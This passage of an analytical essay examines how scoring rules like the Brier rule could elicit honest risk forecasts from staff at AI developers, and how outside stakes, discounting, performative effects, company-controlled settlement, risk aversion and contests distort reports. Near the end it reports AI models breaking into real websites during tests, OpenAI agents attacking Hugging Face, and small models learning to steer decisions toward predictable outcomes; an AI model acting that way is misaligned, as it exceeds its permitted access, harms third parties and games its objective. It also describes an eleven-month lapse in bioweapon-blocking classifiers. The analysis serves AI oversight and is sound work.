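| Payment equally valuable either way | 1 | 5% |
| Payment as soon as the event happens | 1.72 | 8.3% |
| Wealth falls to a sixth after the event | 6 | 24% |

If several of these apply to the same person, the ratios multiply. An engineer with a one in five chance of collecting, heavy losses on her shares and a payment due on the event has a ratio of about 2.1, so if she believes the risk is 5%, she reports just under 10%. The errors would cancel only if the ratios multiplied to exactly 1. Averaging the reports of several staff doesn't reliably remove the errors either. If one engineer expects never to collect and another stands to lose five sixths of her wealth, their average report is 12%, although both believe 5%.

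An auditor who doesn't know which bias is stronger can find out by asking one more question, using a method Tsakas designed for scoring rules that pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Suppose she can fund an extra week of safety testing, which everyone agrees would make the event slightly less likely. She offers the engineer a choice of two coin tosses. The first gives either both a $1,000 prize and the testing, or neither. The second gives either the prize alone or the testing alone. Both tosses offer a 50% chance of each, so the engineer's choice depends only on whether she wants them together. If money is worth more to her when the event does not happen, she will want the prize to come with the testing. So if she chooses the first toss, her original report was too low, and if she chooses the second, it was too high.

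The method shows the direction of the error but not its size. It also gives little incentive when the event is rare. If the testing would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the better toss is worth at most 50 cents more to someone who would have no use for money after the event.

### Fixed dates and short horizons

Hoga and Lehmann prefer to deal with impatience by paying on a fixed date. The auditor asks whether the incident will have happened by 1 January 2032 and pays everyone on that day, even if the incident happened years before. The money then arrives at the same time whether the answer is yes or no. She can ask about several dates if she also wants to know when the incident is likely to happen.

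However, a distant payment is a weak incentive. If an engineer discounts future money at a continuous rate of 20% a year, a score stake of $100,000 paid in five years is worth only about $37,000 to them today. The engineer feels the outside stake now, so it isn't discounted, and the five points of shading in the earlier share-price example would grow to nearly 14.

Asking about the next three months avoids most of the delay, but the event is less likely to happen in such a short period. A 5% risk over five years is about 0.26% per quarter if spread evenly, and the Brier rule barely penalises misreporting at that level. Methods that score people without waiting for the outcome would avoid this trade-off, but they have other problems.

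Hoga and Lehmann consider three other remedies. The elicitor could increase later payments to make up for the wait, or correct the forecasts afterwards, but both would require her to know how impatient each forecaster is. She could also stop rewarding forecasts, but she can't remove every reward. A manager who correctly warns of an incident next month will impress colleagues as soon as it happens, even if no one scores the forecast.

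### Paying before the catastrophe

None of these remedies helps if money will be worthless after the catastrophe. The elicitor can instead pay the forecaster beforehand and ask for the money back if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet is easy to settle because Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date.

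Caplan's end-of-the-world bet with Yudkowsky is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems. If Yudkowsky discounted future money at 3% a year, the bet would be worth taking only if he put the risk of the world ending at about 27% or more. At 5.5% a year, it would be worth taking even if he saw almost no risk. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. A pessimist who could borrow at a lower rate than that would do better with a loan, since it wouldn't have to be repaid after the end of the world either. Yudkowsky also gave a different reason for betting, which was that he hoped to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world.

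A shorter bet reveals more about the bettor's estimate of the risk. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. At a discount rate of 3% over four years, Colbourn's side of the bet makes sense only for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe by then at about 44% or more.

An elicitor who wants a probability instead of a yes or no can build the Brier rule out of such payments. The engineer reports r, receives k(2r − r²) now, and repays 2kr later if there has been no catastrophe. If she values money equally now and later, her expected gain is

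k(2r − r²) − 2kr(1 − p) = kp² − k(r − p)²

The last term is the Brier penalty, so she does best by reporting p. If k is $10,000 and she believes the risk is 10%, reporting 10% gets her $1,900 now, and she owes $2,000 if the world survives, which leaves her $100 ahead on average. If she reported 20%, she would receive $3,600 now and owe $4,000 if the world survives, and would break even on average.

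This restores the incentive to report a risk of extinction honestly, but the report becomes very sensitive to the engineer's impatience. If a dollar next year is worth 97 cents to her today, her best report for a one-year risk of 1% is about 4%. The elicitor could charge interest on the repayment, but misjudging her discount rate by one percentage point would still shift the report by about one point, which is as large as the risk itself.

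The elicitor also has to get the money back. An engineer who expects to leave the company and never repay would profit from overstating the risk. The elicitor could demand a deposit, but locking up the engineer's money would defeat the purpose of paying her early.

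## What if the estimate changes the outcome, or the developer decides what happened?

Suppose an engineer warns that a release could cause a serious incident, the company adds safeguards, and nothing happens. Her warning may have prevented the incident, but the Brier rule penalizes her for it. An estimate that changes the chance of the event it predicts is called a performative forecast. The proof that honest estimates get the best expected score assumes that forecasts have no such effect and that the outcome is recorded correctly. Both assumptions are doubtful at an AI developer, because the company can act on the estimate and may be the only one that knows what happened afterwards.

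### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a release has a 20% chance of causing an incident if the company adds no extra safeguards. For each percentage point of risk the engineer reports, the company adds safeguards that lower the chance by one point. If she reports r, the chance becomes 20% − r, or zero if r is above 20%.

| Report | Chance of an incident afterwards | Expected Brier loss |
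|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.09 |

Only a report of 10% matches the chance it produces. Making this self-consistent report is the natural meaning of honesty here, because she still believes it after the company has reacted. But she does best by reporting 20%. With a score stake k of $100,000, this earns her $5,000 more on average than reporting 10%, because the incident can then no longer happen, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

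In this example the dishonest report also makes everyone safer. Sempere and Lawsen similarly note that the Ebola forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate one. However, the Brier rule rewards certainty even when the more certain outcome is less safe. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. In one group, 90% die without the care and 20% die with it. A forecaster who wants the best score predicts exactly 70% for this group, so the patients get no extra care and most of them die. Her expected loss is 0.13, compared with about 0.41 if she predicts slightly more than 70% and they get the care.

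### How far the best-paid report is from the honest one

Oesterheld and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the report with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent if the report affects the event. To see why, let f(r) be the chance of the event after a report of r. The expected loss is

f(r)(1 − f(r)) + (r − f(r))²

At a self-consistent report the second term is zero, and because it is a square, it stays tiny if she moves r slightly. The same move also changes f(r), and if it pushes f(r) further from 50%, the first term falls by more than the second rises. She therefore gains by moving r slightly in that direction, unless f(r) is exactly 50% or her report has no effect on it at that point.

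Let s be the number of points by which the chance changes for each extra point reported. If her best report is somewhere between 0 and 100% and f is smooth there, it satisfies

r − f(r) = s(r − ½)

The error is therefore at most half of s, and it comes closest to this limit when the report is near 0 or 100%, which is where estimates of disaster usually are. If the honest answer is 1% and each extra point she reports lowers the chance by only 0.02 points, the report with the best expected score is about 1.9%, almost twice the honest answer.

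The error can also go the other way. For example, she may be asked whether the company will restrict a model because of a safety problem, when a high estimate makes a restriction more likely. If the honest answer is 10% and each extra point in her estimate raises the chance by a tenth of a point, she gets the best expected score by reporting 5%, although the chance is then 9.5%. Raising k doesn't help with either error, because the score itself rewards the inaccurate report.

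Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, an elicitor can make the error as small as she likes by using a different proper rule, but this makes the penalties very uneven. The exponential rules they use can keep the error in the last example to one point only if the penalty for a small misreport is about 22,000 times as large at one end of the scale as at the other. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulations with five outcomes and the Brier rule, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, though these were toy cases in which forecasters had a lot of influence over the outcome.

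There may also be several self-consistent reports. In their example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that the actual chance of a run. A forecaster could honestly report any of the three, but her choice would affect how likely the bank is to fail, and the Brier rule gives her a reason to avoid 60%.

One remedy is to ask for a forecast repeatedly, each time treating the company's latest response as fixed. If each percentage point reported lowers a 20% risk by half a point, the forecasts start at 0, move to 20%, 10%, 15% and 12.5%, and eventually settle at 13.3%. If each point lowers the risk by a full point, as in the table, they alternate between 0 and 20% forever. The method also requires a forecaster who doesn't think about how her answer will affect the next round.

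*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers audits instead. In one version, the chance of being caught equals the squared gap between the report and the honest answer. The fine would have to be 3.2 times k, or $320,000, to reduce the five points of shading in the restriction example to one. But as Chan acknowledges, an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as an accurate one, and an auditor who could reliably tell them apart would have little need for the engineer's estimate.

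### Asking about each option separately

The engineer who reported 20% in the first example was correct about what would happen if the company did nothing. An auditor could ask for that estimate directly: "If the company releases the model without this safeguard, what is the chance of a serious incident within six months?" The auditor could also ask about a release with the safeguard. Each estimate is conditional on the company's decision, so it can't become wrong merely because the company acted on it.

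However, the auditor can score only the forecast for the option the company chooses. Suppose the engineer believes that the risk is 3% without the safeguard and 1% with it. The safeguard is expensive, and the company would accept a 3% risk to avoid paying for it. If she reports 10% for the release without it, the company adds the safeguard, and she isn't penalized for exaggerating because the auditor never scores the 10%. Her expected loss falls from 0.0291 to 0.0099, which is worth $1,920 to her if k is $100,000.

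The same trick can make a release more dangerous if forecasters earn money by improving on a market's current estimate. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two job candidates, which also applies to safeguards. Suppose the market puts the risk at 20% without the safeguard and 5% with it, while the engineer believes the figures are 10% and 5%. If she reports this, the company uses the safeguard, and she earns nothing for correcting the 20% estimate. But if she also raises the estimate for the safeguarded release to 11%, the company drops the safeguard. She then expects to earn 0.1² × $100,000, or $1,000, and by her own figures the risk of an incident has doubled to 10%.

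Chen and colleagues prove that a market of this kind can make honesty strictly best only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The company picks at random, usually giving the option that looks best a much higher probability than the others, and the auditor divides each score by the probability of the option chosen. If the company has a 1% chance of leaving out the safeguard, the auditor multiplies the score by 100 when that happens. On average, the larger score offsets the lower probability, so the engineer can't gain by steering the choice.

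This is reasonable for choosing between two safeguards that are both good enough, but not for dangerous releases. One time in a hundred, the company would have to release a model without a safeguard that it believed was necessary. Lowering that chance makes the scores larger. With k at $100,000, the most at stake on one forecast is $10 million if the chance is 1%, and $1 billion if it is 1 in 10,000. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, but they must trust that every option has a chance of being chosen. The company would not really go ahead with the dangerous release, and few engineers would believe that it would.

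### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes a way to avoid this gamble. Two forecasters answer both conditional questions, and each is paid k times the other's Brier loss minus her own, so one's gain is always the other's loss. If both are honest, each expects a payment of zero whichever option the company picks, so neither can profit from making the company choose an easily predicted one.

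Suppose both engineers believe that the risk is 10% without the safeguard and 5% with it. The company takes the lower of their two estimates for each option, then picks the option with the lower risk. If one engineer claims that the risk with the safeguard is 11%, the company still goes by her colleague's 5% and uses the safeguard. The exaggeration costs her 0.06² × $100,000, or $360. If she instead claims that the risk without the safeguard is 1%, the company leaves the safeguard out, and she expects to lose $810 to her colleague.

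Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all options and outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring works. But Hudson assumes that the forecasters have the same information, whereas people usually ask several engineers because they know different things. Hudson also trained small AI models to predict the results of eight possible actions. Models trained with zero-sum scoring became more accurate about all the actions, while models trained without it learned to steer the choice towards actions with predictable results. In some runs the zero-sum models' predictions differed slightly and the models still did well, which is encouraging but weak evidence about employees.

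Joint scoring doesn't address outside stakes. An engineer who would gain $10,000 from an earlier release would pay $810 for it, and under the rule just described, one forecaster's low estimate can get the safeguard dropped. The company could average the two estimates instead, which Hudson shows also works with two forecasters. But if both own shares and understate the risk by the same amount, their scores cancel and neither loses money.

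### Forecasters who can cause the event

Engineers can also affect an incident directly, by fixing a fault or leaving it in place. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that an in-house market on whether a product will be released successfully may reward sabotage.

Under the Brier rule, an engineer who believes that the risk is 5% and reports it expects a loss of 0.0475. If she could cause the incident without being caught, she could report 100% and make it happen, for a loss of zero. At a k of $100,000, sabotage is worth $4,750 to her. Reporting 0% and making sure that the incident doesn't happen is worth the same, though most engineers would find that admirable and sabotage appalling. Once she has reported 5%, though, her incentives are good, because each percentage point by which she lowers the risk is worth $900 to her.

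Shi and colleagues study rules that never reward a forecaster for making things worse. The auditor can turn the Brier rule into one by adding a bonus B whenever there is no incident. The bonus depends only on the outcome, so the engineer's best report stays the same. After reporting r, she is better off without an incident by

B + k(1 − 2r)

This is never negative if B is at least k, so the bonus has to be $100,000. For sixteen engineers, the auditor would pay $1.6 million in bonuses every time nothing went wrong. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any mechanism that never rewards harm costs, in the worst case, roughly n times as much as one that sometimes does.

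A bonus for having no incident also rewards having no *known* incident. Even without that bonus, an engineer who reported 1% loses $98,000 if an incident comes to light. If she is among the few people who could report it, the score gives her a new reason to keep quiet.

### Who decides what happened

Even if nobody hides anything, settlement can go wrong because the question is vague. An auditor might ask whether a model will show "misalignment". Mowshowitz quotes the definition in Anthropic's August risk report, which depends on what a reasonable person would think if they fully understood the situation, perhaps using interpretability tools that don't exist yet. Nobody could use this definition to settle a forecast, though it may be a good one for researchers. Staff may also misread a clear question, as some respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey apparently did.

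A further problem with questions about a company's own thresholds is that the company can reword the thresholds. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report concludes that Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A forecast that the models would cross "the threshold" by August could therefore be right or wrong depending on which wording applied. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, forecasters asked about a threshold are really predicting the company's future judgement.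 The auditor can at least write the current wording into the question.

Even a precise question needs evidence to settle it, and often only the developer has that evidence. Anthropic found three cases of its models breaking into real websites during tests only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed problems of its own. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter (Casar's office, 2026) whether it could affirm that these were the only cases, and which models and what period the review covered. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. If an auditor had asked for forecasts of the number, she could have settled the question wrongly in August, even with the company's full cooperation.

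OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company published an account of its investigation. Newton (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that the attack looked worse once OpenAI gave outside researchers access to more information, and that OpenAI was not required to disclose so much. A question about how serious the attack was might have been answered differently before and after that access.

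An outside judge's verdict depends on what information she can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the publication process. They expect future reviews to have different terms. But reviewers who rely on a company's report can't find an incident that the company itself has missed.

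When the developer decides the answer to a question about itself, that answer may also depend on who wins an internal argument. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August, it added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". According to a review that Anthropic commissioned from its model Claude, senior staff had argued on both sides. Anthropic seems to have chosen the more cautious rating, but a company with worse motives could just as easily have chosen the lower one. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of its risk reports but had not done so.

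### Eleven months without a safeguard

The August report also disclosed a failure that shows how an honest company could settle a question wrongly. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block conversations in which a model might help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but in many cases too weakly to keep out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

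The cause was a marker intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so anyone checking the logs for unblocked conversations would have found none. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk.

Suppose an auditor had asked in June 2025, "Will these classifiers fail to cover more than 10,000 users for at least a month before 1 March 2026?" On 1 March she would have consulted the company and its new report and settled the question as no. Everyone would have acted in good faith, but the correct answer was yes. With the fee and k both at $100,000, an engineer who had said 20% would have received $96,000 instead of the correct $36,000, and a colleague who had said 1% would have received $99,990 instead of $1,990. The wrong answer would have overpaid both of them and put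 the more complacent forecaster ahead.

Whether anyone misused the gap is harder to settle. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that nobody misused the gap, and it exists only because the raw transcripts had survived. But it depends heavily on one AI model's ability to recognise a dangerous conversation. In a separate failure on the same platforms, contractors obtained unauthorised access to several models, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

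Anthropic concluded that the gap implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Undiscovered failures can only turn a yes into a no, so they bias settlement toward no. If an engineer believes that a failure has probability p, and that the company would discover it before settlement with probability d, her best report is d × p, the chance of a yes. If she believes that the risk is 10% and that half of such failures stay hidden, she should report 5%. An auditor who knew that d was one half could double the figure to recover the risk, but estimating d would require knowing how many failures nobody has found.

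## What if staff care more about rank, reputation or avoiding a loss than about the expected score?

People who have no stake in an event may still misreport its probability under the Brier rule. The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that a forecaster wants the highest average payment. Many people would rather have a safer payment, a higher rank than their colleagues or a better reputation with their manager.

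### Why caution pulls reports toward 50%

Suppose an engineer believes the risk of an incident is 5%, and the fee and the score stake k are both $100,000. If she reports 5%, she receives $99,750 if nothing happens but $9,750 if there is an incident. Reporting 10% would give her $99,000 or $19,000. The higher report costs her $250 on average, but it improves her worst outcome by $9,250, so a cautious person might well choose it. An extremely cautious person would report 50%, which pays $75,000 whatever happens.

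*Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves that risk-averse forecasters shift the probabilities they report for yes-or-no questions toward 50%, and that more risk-averse forecasters shift them further. The formula for dollars of unequal worth gives the size of the shift. Here a dollar is worth more to the engineer after an incident because the score payment itself has left her poorer. If she has $100,000 in savings, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her wealth, her best reports are as follows.

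| Fee and score stake k | Best report at a belief of 5% |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5.0% |
| $10,000 | 5.4% |
| $100,000 | 8.3% |
| $1 million | 13.8% |

Raising k to outweigh an outside stake therefore creates another error. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that some kinds of risk-averse people instead shade less as k grows, and that k makes no difference for others. They also show that a larger fixed fee reduces the shading if people become less cautious as they get richer. Paying this engineer a fixed fee of $1 million, with k still at $100,000, would lower her report from 8.3% to 5.4%. Paying sixteen engineers this way would cost about $16 million.

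Switching to another proper rule is unlikely to help. Chambers and colleagues find that the quadratic (Brier) rule keeps reports closest to the truth under two standard models of risk aversion.

The usual fix is to pay in lottery tickets, as Hossain and Okui (2013) propose in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. The person asking for the estimate draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays a fixed prize if the engineer's Brier loss is below it, so a loss of 0.09 gives her a 91% chance of winning. Because she gets either the prize or nothing, even a very cautious person would prefer a higher chance of winning. However, this works only if everything she gains or loses from the event also comes in lottery tickets, as Armantier and Treich (2010) point out in *Eliciting Beliefs*, and no employer pays bonuses or shares that way.

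### Experiments with dice and urns

Armantier and Treich tested the quadratic rule on 301 people, mostly university students, in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. The outcomes of 30 events depended on two ten-sided dice, so the experimenters knew every true probability. For each event, participants chose a pair of payments from a table, and each choice implied a probability. One group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Another could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary. A third group saw the larger payments but knew they were hypothetical and that each member would receive the same flat fee.

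The table gives results for the simplest events. The slope is how many points reports rose for each extra point of true probability near the middle of the scale, so honest reports would have a slope of 1. The last column is derived from the curves Armantier and Treich fitted to the reports.

| Payment | Slope | Implied report for a 5% event |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $9 | 0.74 | 13% |
| Up to $88 | 0.29 | 35% |
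| Hypothetical | 0.90 | 7% |

Paying ten times as much made the reports far less accurate. Two of the ten simplest events had probabilities of 3% and 5%, but the 43 people in the high-pay group gave only one report below 7% or above 93% in total, compared with 46 from the 43 people in the low-pay group. Participants whose payment was hypothetical showed the least bias, but they answered more carelessly and more often ranked a less likely event above a more likely one.

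Participants also shaded more when the probability was harder to work out. At normal pay, the slope fell from 0.74 to 0.49 when the event depended on the sum of the two dice. Estimating the risk of a new model is much harder than working out that probability.

Other groups had something to gain from the event itself. A 2,000-franc bonus if the event occurred lowered their reported probabilities, but by less than theory predicts. In theory, participants should have understated every probability above 25%, but on average they understated only those above about 42%. The earlier formulas may therefore overstate how far ordinary people respond to such stakes. When participants could bet on the events, they tended to bet heavily on likely ones while reporting lower probabilities for them than the control group did. They seemed to be using the score as insurance against losing the bet. An engineer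 who can trade her company's shares could use her score the same way.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that lottery tickets did not remove the pull toward 50%, which suggests that risk aversion is not the whole explanation. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance, such as 80%, that a red urn would be selected rather than a blue one, and then asked for that chance. To answer honestly, a student only had to repeat the number. The prize was $8, and about 60 students took part in each version.

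In one version of the experiment, students saw the chance of winning for each possible answer, and 41.5% of answers were false. In another, students were told only that an honest answer gave the best chance of winning, and 21.7% were false. Only 15% of the students who saw the numbers were honest every time, compared with half of those who did not. False answers leaned toward 50% only in the group that saw the numbers.

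Students seem to have given false answers because the possible gain looked larger than the possible loss. Someone who says 70% instead of 80% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and lowers it from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. Because the red urn is four times as likely, the overall chance of winning falls by one percentage point. Students who were more risk-averse in other tasks were no more likely to answer this way. When students had a calculator that worked out the overall chance, false answers fell to 32.5%, though this drop could be due to luck.

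Overstating the risk looks even more attractive when the event is rare. An engineer who believes that a risk is 1% but reports 11% raises her chance of a prize after an incident from 2% to 21%, and her overall chance of a prize again falls by only one percentage point.

Danz and colleagues saw the same effect when people judged themselves. Without the numbers, men put their chance of winning an arithmetic tournament 15 percentage points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. An auditor could miss a real disagreement between a developer's safety team and its product team in the same way.

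Describing the payment procedure in words, without a table of chances, kept false answers down to 24.5%. An elicitor could copy this, but AI engineers can easily work out the numbers themselves, and she shouldn't keep the formula secret if she wants outsiders to check the payments.

The evidence is mixed on whether paying for accuracy improves forecasts. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid forecasts were better than unpaid ones. A more recent online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, summarized in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, suggests that schemes that reward honesty in theory do not always produce better data than simply asking. But most of these experiments favor simply asking, because their participants have no reason to lie. They don't measure how much a score would restrain an engineer whose bonus depends on a release.

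### When only the best score wins

Organizations often give a prize to the best forecaster instead of paying everyone by score. Suppose sixteen engineers all believe that a risk is 10%, and the one with the lowest Brier loss wins a bonus, with ties broken at random. If all of them are honest, each has a 1 in 16 chance of winning. But if one engineer reports 9% instead, she wins outright whenever there is no incident, which raises her chance to 90%. Her colleagues can undercut her in turn, until everyone reports 0.

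At that point one engineer can do better by reporting 100%. She then wins if there is an incident, and that 10% chance is better than the 1 in 16 she gets by reporting 0 like the others. The contest can settle there, with fifteen reports of 0 and one of 100%, although everyone believes the risk is 10%. If they all believed it was 5%, no one would gain by reporting 100%, because 5% is less than 1 in 16, and the auditor would receive sixteen reports of 0.

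*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example from a contest to predict college basketball results. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled what his competitors were likely to submit as well as who would win each game. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The paper also cites a model in which a simple average of such strategic forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. A contest therefore doesn't have to ruin the group's estimate, although it can, as the sixteen reports of 0 show.

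Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot always make honesty strictly best unless it picks the winner partly at random. In their first design, each of n forecasters wins with probability

(1/n) × (1 + average loss of the others − own loss)

A forecaster's report affects only her own loss, so she has the best chance of winning if she minimizes her expected loss, which she does by reporting honestly. Caution doesn't distort her report either, at least in theory, because this is another lottery for a single prize. The incentive is the same as under ordinary Brier pay with k equal to the prize divided by the number of forecasters. For sixteen engineers, a prize of $1.6 million gives each the same incentive as a k of $100,000, so an outside stake distorts their reports as much as it would under ordinary Brier pay with that k.

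The disadvantage is that the best forecaster usually loses, because her chance of winning cannot exceed 2/n with n entrants, or 12.5% with sixteen. The second design holds a separate lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win, but forecasters must believe that the questions are independent, and questions about one model's faults rarely are.

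The lotteries can also need a very large number of questions to pick the better forecaster. Suppose two forecasters answer questions about events with a 50% chance, and one always says 50% while the other always says 40%. By the two-standard-error test used earlier, an elicitor who adds up their losses needs about 400 questions to tell them apart. The lotteries need about 40,000 to pick the better forecaster with similar confidence. If the events have a 1% chance, and one forecaster says 1% while the other says 0.1%, adding up losses takes about 2,000 questions and the lotteries take about 600 million. The logarithmic rule would separate the forecasters better, but its penalties are unlimited, and Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest reporting can rank people by such a rule.

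Paying each person by her own score, without a contest, is simpler. But if the company also publishes a leaderboard, it still creates a contest if staff care about their place on it.

### What observers reward

An engineer may also want to seem well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that this wish can make forecasters too timid. In their model, observers judge how good a forecaster's information was by comparing each forecast with what happened.

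Suppose everyone expects ten incidents next year, but an engineer's own tests, taken alone, point to twenty. If she trusts both sources equally, her honest forecast is fifteen. Observers who assume she is honest will infer from this that her tests pointed to twenty, and will later judge the tests by how close twenty was to the actual number. But she expects about fifteen incidents, so she would rather have them think that her tests pointed to fifteen. She can make them think so by forecasting 12.5, the average of ten and fifteen, which is closer to the common view than her honest forecast is.

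If observers expect this, they stop believing the engineer's exact figures. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts are then imprecise but no longer shaded. The engineer may be able to convince people that she expects more incidents than usual, but not tell them how many more. If observers reward only the best forecaster, forecasts instead differ from one another too much.

The wish to look well informed is particularly harmful when the event is rare. Suppose 5% of releases cause an incident, and an engineer's tests give a warning for 80% of the dangerous releases and 20% of the safe ones. After a warning, she puts the risk at about 17%. If observers only check whether her verdict was right, she has about an 83% chance of looking competent if she says the tests found nothing. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people who wanted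 to seem well informed were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, and there is little uncertainty about an event with a 5% chance.

A published Brier score can put this motive to good use, because the engineer gets her best expected score by saying 17%. If each 0.01 reduction in her average loss is worth $1,000 to her career, her reputation adds $100,000 to k. This requires managers to reward scores in proportion. If they promote only the person with the best score, they create a winner-take-all contest.

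Publishing scores does much less to encourage honesty if people judge an engineer by the risk estimate she gives. A manager who wants a release to go ahead may think her disloyal as soon as she reports a 20% risk, while an audience that wants regulation may admire her for it. Both react months before anyone can compute a score, so a reputation for loyalty or for raising the alarm can distort her report, just as any other outside stake would.

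Her record may not prove her right later, either. If ten independent releases each carry a 10% risk and she reports it honestly, there is a 35% chance that none causes an incident. In that case, her colleagues may remember her as an alarmist, and her published score will be worse than that of someone who said 0% every time.

Most employees probably have several of these motives at once. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, competition and bias in one model and illustrates how to estimate it from data. An auditor with sixteen answers to a single survey would have far too little data to estimate such a model.

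### Would anonymity make staff honest?

Making forecasts anonymous removes only the rewards and penalties that depend on knowing who gave which estimate. A manager cannot punish an engineer for a number he cannot trace to her, but the release date and the share price still depend on the group's answer, and she cares about them as much as before. Anonymity also removes the public record that gave her a reason to be accurate.

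Suppose the score payment gives each of two engineers a k of $100,000, and the value of a good public record raises it to $200,000. Each engineer also loses $100 outside the score for every point of risk they report, but for different reasons.

| | Worried mainly about her manager | Worried mainly about her shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per point from the manager's reaction | $80 | $20 |
| Cost per point from the share price | $20 | $80 |
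| Shading if named | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Shading if anonymous | 1 point | 4 points |

Anonymity makes the first engineer more honest but the second less honest, so whoever collects the estimates should find out what staff fear before promising anonymity. It is probably worth having at a developer where people mostly fear their managers.

Anonymity also makes bad answers harder to correct. Nobody can go back to an anonymous respondent who has misread the question, as Anthropic did with five people in its Opus 4.6 survey. The highest estimate might have come from a campaigner, or the lowest from the person in charge of the launch, and nobody could take that into account.

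Complete anonymity would rule out scoring, because somebody has to know which forecast was the engineer's in order to pay her. A practical alternative is for an outside elicitor to keep the names and hide them from the employer. Paying by lottery helps, because the result usually reveals less about her forecast than an ordinary Brier payment does. If there is no incident, an engineer who said 10% has a 99% chance of the prize and one who said 1% has a 99.99% chance, so a manager who hears that she won learns almost nothing about her forecast. After an incident, the chances are 19% and 2%, so a win would strongly suggest the higher forecast.

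A staff member's reasons may identify her even if her payment does not. If only one person tested the model for biological risks, everyone will know who wrote the answer about them. The elicitor could pass on her estimate without her reasons, but the company would then have little basis for deciding whether to take it seriously.

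## Does paying for accuracy correct insiders who believe what suits them?

Paying for accuracy improves the answers of people who reply carelessly or say what they would like to be true. It helps much less when people sincerely believe the convenient answer, because they already expect that answer to earn the most.

The payment could still help by giving insiders a reason to check their work, but those who are sure they have no bias have the least incentive to look for one. Suppose an engineer believes that a risk is 10%, the score stake k is $100,000, and a week spent rereading the test results would either leave her estimate at 10% or raise it to 30%. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the extra accuracy is worth $1,000 to her, but if she thinks there is only a 5% chance that she has missed something, it is worth $190.

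### Answers that a dollar or two can change

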